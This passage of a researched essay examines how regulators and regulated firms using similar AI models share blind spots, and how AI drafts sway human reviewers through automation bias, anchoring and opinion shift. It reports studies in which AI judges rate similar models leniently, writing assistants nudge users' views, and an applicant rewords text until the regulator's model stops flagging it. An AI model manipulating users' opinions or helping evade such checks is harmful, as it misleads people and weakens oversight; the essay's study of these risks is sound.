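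In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the trial cases. In the million-input test, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A firm and its regulator also work from the same rulebook, so an ambiguous rule could mislead both even if their tools had nothing in common.

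Correlated errors reduce the value of a second check but seldom eliminate it. Checking the AI-written programs against one another still prevented many failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three that went by majority vote failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Error correlation measures how much more often two checkers make mistakes on the same cases than chance would produce. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Suppose that a firm's check misses a fault with probability p, the regulator's check misses it with probability q, and the error correlation is φ. The probability that both miss it is

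pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The term pq is the chance that the firm and the regulator both miss when their errors are unrelated, and the rest is the extra risk from shared errors. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the firm's score has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)) and the regulator's has one of √(q(1−q)). The product of these standard deviations and the correlation between the scores is the scores' covariance. For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance equals the amount by which the chance of both missing exceeds pq.

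The bank and examiner in the earlier example each missed 10% of bad loans. With p = q = 0.1, the square root equals 0.09, so both miss a given bad loan 1% of the time at φ = 0, 6.4% at φ = 0.6 and 10% at φ = 1. The examiner catches 90 of every 100 bad loans that the bank missed at φ = 0, but only 36 at φ = 0.6.

The examiner's overall accuracy is the same in all three cases. An agency that tests its AI tool against reference answers, as the British regulators do, would therefore give the tool the same score whether or not it shared the firm's blind spots. To detect shared blind spots, the agency has to test the tool on the cases the firm got wrong.

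A second formula covers larger groups. If n checkers have an average error correlation of ρ between pairs, they are worth

n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten checkers at ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Recruiting more barely helps, because at that correlation even a thousand are worth fewer than two. A regulator, a court and a newspaper that all relied on similar models, with errors correlated at 0.5, would be worth one and a half independent checks on a company instead of three.

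The formula gives the number of independent checkers whose average error rate would have the same random variation as the group's. It does not imply that two people could replace the ten, and it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Different AI models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give a third. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement must come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But the more accurate two models were,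 the more often their errors matched.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, using a different measure, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated.

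Their other experiment is closer to what a regulator does. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%. A regulator's AI tool could likewise be too lenient on a document that a firm wrote using a similar model.

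Most of those models are now out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a question. Each matched the reference choice 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the second formula, the three were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

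*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were unrelated. About half of the confusions on those items came from one habit, seeing a contradiction where there was none. A person who saw all nine judges agree would naturally have felt sure of the answer.

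Using a different kind of model may not prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They gave three language models the cases in which one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer. The language models made the same mistake as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were unrelated.

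The highest correlations may be inflated, because these studies count any departure from the reference answer as an error, and reference answers are sometimes wrong. When one is, good models that all answer correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers in a two-choice test are wrong, and that two models each make genuine errors on 4% of the questions, independently of each other. Their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46.

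Hossain and colleagues checked whether bad reference answers could explain the correlation by reversing 1% to 10% of them, and the correlation among the ten smaller judges barely changed. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad reference answers had little effect on their measured correlation. For models that are right 92% of the time, bad reference answers could account for much of the apparent correlation. Knight and Leveson's result is less vulnerable to this objection because they could open each program and find the faulty line.

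### Whether a different supplier helps

Studies seem to disagree about how much a regulator would reduce shared errors by buying its model from a different company than the firms it oversees. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from one company were more likely to share a wrong answer than two from different companies, by about two percentage points in one collection and seven in the other, which suggests that changing supplier helps a little. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit among the most capable models, where the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

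The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Gemini models averaged 87% accuracy and the other three models 92%, and more accurate models tend to share more errors, so the difference in accuracy could hide a small benefit from switching companies. That benefit would also be hard to detect with only six top models in the comparison, three of them from one company. Neither study supports treating a second supplier as an independent source of judgment.

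A product's brand is also a poor guide to how much its model differs from others. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Pairing models of different strength reduced the overlap in their errors much more. The correlation between one of the top models and one of the smaller open-weight models averaged only 0.07. By the first formula, two top models that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 4.8% of questions. If a smaller model that errs 34% of the time replaces the second one, both are wrong on only about 3.6%, so the much weaker checker misses fewer errors. But it would also wrongly dispute about 30% of the answers, compared with 3% for the stronger one, and a regulator's staff would have to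 sort through those false alarms.

Using the same model does not guarantee identical errors either. Perez-Cruz and colleagues got different lists of discrepancies from repeated runs. Instructions may also affect which errors a model makes. Hossain and colleagues put the same questions to each small model in two ways. On one set of questions, a model's two sets of answers shared no more errors than the answers of different models did, but on another set they shared clearly more. Two products built on one model may or may not, therefore, differ more in their mistakes than their common origin suggests.

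### From test questions to regulatory files

Most of these experiments used short questions with a known answer, and none used a licence application or a bank's risk report. An official reading a long file has to notice what is missing, follow a calculation through several appendices and decide whether an assumption is reasonable. Goel and colleagues say they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions because there is not yet a precise way to evaluate free text.

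In the test most similar to office work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 people's résumés fitted 30 jobs. The models' deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. However, suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, so some of this correlation may come from the models sharing an opinion that one human rater didn't hold, rather than making the same mistakes.

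Errors could be less correlated in practice than in these tests, because the firm and the regulator give their tools different instructions and documents, and people at both organizations correct the output. The regulator may also ask a different question. For example, a firm may use a model to describe its cooling system, while the regulator uses one to assess whether the system would survive an earthquake.

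Firms can also make the overlap worse without meaning any harm. Suppose an applicant runs its draft through the model that the regulator uses, and corrects all ten faults it finds before submitting the file. The application is now better, but the regulator's copy of the model will find very little, because the remaining faults are mostly ones it can't detect. If officials take the clean result as a sign that the application is sound, they are counting one check twice. A dishonest applicant could keep rewording a weak passage until the model stopped flagging it.

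Mistakes tended to coincide in multiple-choice questions, ratings and computer programs, so the tendency should carry over to agencies that use AI. Its size in a given agency is unknown until someone measures it there, so it would be wrong to use the 0.56 from a test of AI judges as an estimate for a nuclear regulator or a bank supervisor.

### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing is a good place to look for shared models because companies and the government are both using AI to speed it up. In the United States, a company that wants to build a reactor submits a long safety case to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff review it. The industry is well aware of the danger of common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several pieces of equipment. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, maintains a database of these failures for the NRC.

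The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an internal chatbot, SimplifAI, that runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions from the agency's own documents, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency launched it in August 2025, and its use is optional. By March 2026 the NRC was also testing other OpenAI and Google models on public data and planning to offer more AI through Microsoft 365. Its plans for 2026 include AI for licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. In June an official said that AI was already shortening reviews, according to Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026).

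On the applicants' side, Everstar offers an AI tool, Gordian, that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The US Department of Energy used it to turn the preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into sections like those of an NRC application. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, the department wants AI to write first drafts and experts to refine and review them. Idaho National Laboratory is working with Microsoft on another system for preparing permit and licence applications (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). Holmes and McLaughlin report in *U.S. Taps Microsoft, OpenAI Tech to Cut Nuclear Red Tape* that the laboratory's staff have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for routine work such as reviewing research papers.

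Microsoft and OpenAI appear as suppliers on both sides, but there is no public evidence that an applicant and the NRC have used the same model on the same application. The Department of Energy's announcement names the cloud Gordian runs on, Azure, but not the model, and Azure offers models from several companies. SimplifAI answers staff questions, and nothing published shows that it assesses safety cases. The NRC could show whether the models overlap by asking applicants to name the model behind each AI-drafted section and publishing the same information about its own reviews.

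Both sides also use the same documents. Gordian can draw on the NRC's public document database, which holds the agency's guidance and past decisions, and SimplifAI relies on NRC documents too. This is mostly desirable, because applicants ought to follow NRC guidance. But an old safety analysis with a mistake in it could appear in the applicant's draft as a precedent and again in the reviewer's search as support for that draft. Redoing the calculation would protect a reviewer much better than asking a second chatbot.

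Shared models may also become common after licensing. The operators of nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to use AI in their operations in 2026, and most have done so, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). If NRC inspectors come to use similar tools, the question of shared errors will arise for the daily running of plants as well as for new designs.

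The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) opposes any use of generative AI to speed up nuclear licensing and connects it to the AI industry's demand for electricity. Shared errors are a further, more specific concern. A reactor that has passed two reviews looks safer than one that has passed only one, but it may not be much safer if both reviews relied on similar models.

### Banks and their supervisors

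Finance has better figures. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 628 organisations, including financial firms, AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators. It found that 69% of respondents used OpenAI's models, which news coverage in April 2026 reported as relying on OpenAI. The survey asked which companies' models an organisation used, so an organisation that tries ChatGPT once a month and a bank that runs its fraud checks on it could both count as users. The 69% therefore doesn't show how many respondents rely or depend on OpenAI.

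Regulators were less likely than financial firms to use models from OpenAI (48%, or 62 of 130, compared with 76%), Google (22% compared with 57%) or Anthropic (12% compared with 35%). Almost a quarter of regulators used no foundation model, but among regulators that used one, about 63% used OpenAI's.

If regulators and firms choose their suppliers independently, a randomly chosen regulator and a randomly chosen firm would both use OpenAI about 36% of the time. They would use the same OpenAI model for the same work no more often than that, and probably far less. The two may use different versions, and there is no shared error to worry about when a supervisor drafts speeches with a model that a bank uses for customer service. Also, 81% of regulators were still exploring AI or running pilots.

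Most supervisors could not work out how much the AI models they use overlap with those used by the firms they oversee. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reports that only 24% of the authorities surveyed collect data on how the industry uses AI, and that 43% have no plans to start within two years. A supervisor who doesn't know which model a bank used to write its risk report can't tell whether her own tool is a separate check on it.

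The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that dependence on the same few providers could turn a local disruption into one that affects the whole financial system. Such an outage is also a common-mode failure, but everyone notices it immediately, whereas banks and supervisors could share a blind spot for years without knowing about it.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more correlated. If many banks underestimated the same risk for this reason, a supervisor would normally hope to spot the error by comparing their estimates with her own. If her estimate came from a similar model, she might find that the banks agreed with one another and with her, and be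 reassured.

### Human experts share blind spots too

Human judgment was never fully independent, so it would be unfair to compare AI tools with an ideal of independence. Bank examiners and risk managers take the same courses, read the same textbooks and often move between each other's employers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and their regulators both relied on a few rating agencies that badly misjudged mortgage securities. The shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment also support this objection, since all 27 programmers were human. If two people already share many errors, giving them similar models may not make things much worse.

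Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI and human raters gives only a hint about whether AI judges share more errors than people do. It covered six sets of essays, answers and conversations, each rated by AI and by several people. On every set except one of essays by language learners, the AI judges agreed with one another more than a typical person agreed with the average of the other raters. People's ratings therefore varied more in most cases, but some of that variation may have come from careless or tired raters, which would not help anyone find faults. The study also treated the human ratings as correct, so it could not measure how often people made the same mistakes.

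Even if AI tools make highly correlated errors, a firm and its regulator might together miss fewer faults by using them, provided the tools are accurate enough. If a firm's expert and a regulator's expert each missed 20% of faults, with an error correlation of 0.3, both would miss the same fault 8.8% of the time. If each instead used a model that missed only 8%, with a correlation of 0.56, both would miss it 4.8% of the time, a little over half as often. The experts' figures are invented and the models' come from a different task, and other numbers could reverse the result.

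An experiment could test whether a firm and its regulator miss more of the same faults when they use the same AI model. Researchers would plant realistic faults in old regulatory files and send each file through a firm's check and then a regulator's. They would compare the share of faults that get past both checks under four arrangements: neither side uses AI, both use the same model, they use models from different companies, or only the firm uses one. Participants would have to work as they normally do, with the usual deadlines, because the outcome also depends on how readily they accept a tool's output.

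The researchers should also record which faults get through. If two experts overlook a faulty valve calculation at one plant, another pair may well catch the same mistake at the next. If every applicant and the regulator use the same model, it could miss the mistake at every plant. Even if shared models let fewer faults through in total, the remaining faults could be the same everywhere, and a single event could expose them all at once.

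Such an experiment would need about 600 planted faults in each arrangement to reliably tell a double-miss rate of 4.8% from one of 8.8%. That is probably too many for one agency, but several could share the work, and each would learn something about its own tools.

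## How AI drafts and recommendations influence the people who check them

Agencies usually respond to the worry about shared errors by saying that a person reviews whatever the AI tool produces, and the public seems to find this reassuring. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. People considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap in some groups and narrowed it in others. This happened even when the reviewer gave the case minimal scrutiny, so public confidence in human review is poor evidence that the review works.

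### Three kinds of influence

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The New York Times reporter who printed an AI tool's summary as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre clearly showed this bias, because comparing the summary with the speech would have exposed the mistake. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, blames automation bias for the withdrawn court rulings in Mississippi and New Jersey. That explanation fits the corrected Mississippi order better than the original rulings, which, according to the judges, nobody had reviewed.

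Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or framing a person sees, and it can happen even when a draft contains no errors. Suppose a judge would sentence a burglar to 18 months based on the case file alone, but an AI draft proposes 36. She finds that harsh and cuts it to 28. Although she disagreed with the draft and changed it, her sentence is ten months longer than it would have been without it.

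Attitude shift occurs when people adopt a view that a tool suggested and keep it after they stop using the tool. Suppose an official at a consumer protection agency has no firm opinion on whether to ban a bank fee. She writes a memo with an AI assistant whose suggestions keep favouring disclosure over a ban. A week later she argues for disclosure in a meeting where nobody is using AI. A real case would be very hard to document, because the official would sincerely describe the opinion as her own.

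These influences require different safeguards. Checking every quotation against its source would have kept the false one out of the Times, but it would not have shortened the burglar's sentence. Removing the tool would protect the judge's next decision but might not restore the official's original opinion.

### Following wrong advice

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

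An AI tool can cause strong automation bias and still improve decisions overall. Suppose an examiner working alone judges 80% of files correctly. With an AI tool, she judges 95% of files correctly when its advice is right and 45% when it is wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, her overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%, so she makes half as many mistakes as before. At the same 95% and 45% rates, any tool that was right more than 70% of the time would improve her accuracy.

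Reviewing the tool's output has made the examiner more accurate but less independent. She now catches fewer than half of the tool's errors, although she might have judged most of the files it got wrong correctly on her own. If the bank she examines used the same model, the bank is most likely to have made mistakes on those same files.

The experiment closest to a court's daily work gave a more encouraging result. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors for default judgments, which are rulings in the collector's favor because the debtor has not responded. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to find mistakes. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements.

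In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% should have led to a smaller award. The researchers then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that recommends whether each requirement is met and highlights the supporting passages in the files. In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took about a quarter less time. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the debt collector had asked for too much, while students without it caught 11.

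The students with the assistant followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but they rejected most of its mistakes. One likely reason is that the assistant made checking easy. A student can compare a quoted payment date with the original page in seconds, whereas a radiologist cannot look up the right answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that is consistent with this explanation. Its 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

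A highlighted passage helps less when the problem lies elsewhere in the file. The Los Angeles files averaged about 55 pages, and a student who confirmed a quotation on page 2 might not have looked for a conflicting record on page 40. The students also had ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's staff have.

### Judges and anchors

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* found that experienced legal professionals gave longer sentences after seeing a higher sentencing demand, even when they knew that the number was random or had thrown the dice themselves to produce it. Expertise did not reduce the effect. A high number apparently brought incriminating arguments to mind more easily. An AI-drafted ruling supplies the arguments as well as the number, so reminding a judge that it is only a draft is unlikely to remove its influence.

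Judges had such biases long before AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists evidence of anchoring, hindsight bias, bias against outsiders, and extreme differences in how judges decided randomly assigned asylum cases. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to courts, argues in *Invisible judgments* that well-designed tools could show judges their own biases.

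An AI draft may therefore only replace one anchor with another. But a judge knows whose interests a prosecutor represents, and the defence can answer the prosecutor's demand for ten years in open court. An AI draft has no obvious partisan source, and the defence may never learn that it existed.

Court sentences in Virginia suggest that AI recommendations influence judges, though judges don't follow them mechanically. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Software scored each offender's risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives such as probation for those at low risk. Judges who used it imposed markedly less jail time, but they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders, a sign that human review can add bias as well as remove it.

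### Writing assistants that change opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those writing without AI to write a paragraph supporting that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

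A larger study from 2026, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, found the same effect on more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people (abstract reproduced in beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*). Participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). The suggestions had more effect than ready-written arguments. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased argument themselves when they use the assistant, which makes it more persuasive to them (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

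*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examines how AI suggestions influence writers, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less room for their own ideas. They did not notice the influence, and they felt in full control because they could, in principle, edit anything. Agencies rely on the same ability to edit when they say their staff remain in charge.

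These experiments show that a one-sided assistant can change opinions within a single session, but not whether the change lasts or whether people who write about a subject for a living are as easily influenced. The researchers also biased the assistants on purpose, and no supplier is known to have done this with an assistant it provided to a regulator.

Ordinary AI models can change a text's meaning without such instructions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive AI use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Models also changed the meaning of existing essays significantly, even when asked to correct only the grammar. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that AI tools nudged social media posts towards one side of a debate despite instructions to preserve the meaning. If an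 inspector writes that a valve is unsafe, an AI edit could change this to say only that concerns about it remain.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined AI-written reviews at a leading AI conference, where 21% of all reviews were written by AI. These gave papers scores that were one point higher on average. Reviewing is closer to a regulator's work than essay writing is, because a reviewer's job is to find faults. However, the reviewers who had AI write their reviews may have been less demanding to begin with.

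### The rule-bound judge

A consistent tendency in a model's drafts would matter more than random errors because it would push many judges the same way. To look for one, Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia and had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

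Judges in one experiment were influenced by sympathy but not much by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as had law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the model remained just as strict when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. AI models followed the rules on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute without mistakes, while judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or law wrong.

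Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, which it had not done in Posner and Saran's test, but they were still far more rigid than people. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently.

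Many people would defend this strictness, because they think a judge should follow precedent and should not favour a likeable defendant. Posner answers that experienced judges know when a rule would produce an unjust result, and he asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A formalist draft would make no difference in cases where the rule and justice agree. When a case calls for an exception, the draft would make the harsh result seem natural, and the judge would have to argue against it. This is a prediction, because these experiments compared the model's decisions with those of judges and did not test how judges respond to its drafts.

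*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' own and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, but a machine that always gave the average sentence would have scored perfectly without considering the case. If judges start from AI drafts, defendants may get more equal treatment, but appeal courts will see fewer competing answers to hard questions.

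Katz and Zamir's results also make the standing instructions in a legal AI product more important. An instruction to apply the law strictly could change the drafts judges receive, and judges normally don't see that instruction.

### Warnings, explanations and training

Warnings have done little to reduce these influences. In the Cornell Tech study, warning people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their opinions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that take the user's side in a personal conflict. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A notice that AI can make mistakes is therefore a weak safeguard for an agency.

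Explanations of AI advice have mixed effects on the people who check it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, while explanations that helped people check the evidence reduced it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports fairer decisions in an experiment on parole, though fairer decisions are not necessarily more independent.

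Training looks more promising. In an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave 1,197 judges access to JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with Pakistani law. Another 180 judges received the chatbot with a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. The targeted training encouraged judges to use the tool more for bounded tasks, such as improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions whose answers are hard to verify.

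About a fifth of all prompts asked JudgeGPT for the best decision, or for legal reasoning or an opinion with little input from the judge, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Training reduced the share of inappropriate requests but did not eliminate them.

A district with a typical number of trained JudgeGPT users resolved 6.3% more cases than average, and appeals fell slightly. The judges' opinions contained more AI-written text but showed little change in bias by gender or religion. However, fewer appeals don't prove that judges reasoned independently, because the appeals went to other judges in the same courts, some of whom may have had the same chatbot. The researchers also used a GPT model to compare the quality of opinions from before and after the experiment. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices about as often as they agreed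 with each other, but models tend to favour work that resembles their own.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output from a machine. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount this case in *What is Human in Judgment*. They measured both kinds of mistake in 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the public's did. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they cannot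 prove it.

Deciding before seeing the advice may help people resist wrong advice, since they have their own answer to defend, but it does not protect them completely. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system with a known bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 33% of the time. Their own judgments also became more biased after working with it.

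Doctors in a real clinical trial seem to have resisted the AI's influence better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the doctors could examine the patients themselves, while an official who receives only an AI summary has no comparable source of evidence.

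### Students, crowd workers and officials

Experiments with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs, and three other studies of such experts found only weak effects. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, while a bank examiner may have to defend a mistake to a supervisor.

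How well students can stand in for officials depends on the effect being studied. Students are reasonable substitutes for new law clerks checking whether a file contains a signed declaration, but poor ones for judges weighing precedent against sympathy, because students and judges decided differently in the war crimes experiment. Results from students may apply better to anchoring, since expertise offers little protection against it. The main experiments on attitude shift provide very little evidence about officials, whose opinions on their own subject may be firmer than most people's views about social media.

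Experiments with experts can still give misleading results if the experts use AI differently than they would at work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge could become more responsive to an algorithm after seeing its recommendations in a larger share of cases. A trial that shows recommendations in only half the cases could underestimate the effect of showing them in all cases.

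The tool's error rate matters too. In earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in one set of 40, enough to make an attentive reader suspicious. An examiner whose tool makes one serious mistake in 500 files might work for months without seeing one and have little reason to expect it.

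## Loss of in-house expertise

If an AI tool makes one serious mistake in 500 files, the examiner using it will probably catch the mistake only if she could have judged that file without the tool. To drop a bad tool and carry on, her agency needs enough fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and records to do its work without AI. If it has none, it has to accept what the tool produces, even when it doubts the results.

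### How fallback capacity disappears

A round of layoffs or a resignation offer can empty a department of experienced staff in months. Headcount is a poor measure of the damage, because an office that replaces ten senior engineers with ten graduates stays the same size. A better measure is the number of people who have done the whole job unaided, such as a full bank examination, and could lead one now.

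The staff who stay can get out of practice, probably over months or years. An agency could measure this by having them work on some files without the AI tool and comparing the results with their work from before it was introduced. An agency that didn't test them beforehand can't create that baseline later.

New examiners, law clerks and reporters may never learn the job, because they usually start with routine work, such as summarising files, checking citations or sitting through council meetings, and this is also the easiest work to give to AI. The loss is slow to show because senior colleagues still have the skills. If an office of 40 examiners replaces two of them each year, and no recruit learns to examine a bank by hand after the tool arrives, 38 of the 40 can still do it after one year and 20 after ten. To notice the problem early, the office would have to compare its recruits' unaided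 work with that of earlier recruits at the same stage.

An office can also lose its records, for example when the only index to its files is inside a supplier's product. This is easier to prevent than the loss of expertise, because the office can keep its own copy.

### Staff cuts that AI has to cover

About 317,000 people left the US federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined it, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The net loss was roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce. In March 2025 HHS announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, but said it would spare product reviewers and inspectors. These totals don't show how many of those who left were the only ones who knew how to do a particular task.

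Some officials now say they have too few people to check AI's work. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Rojas said the department no longer had the resources for it, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

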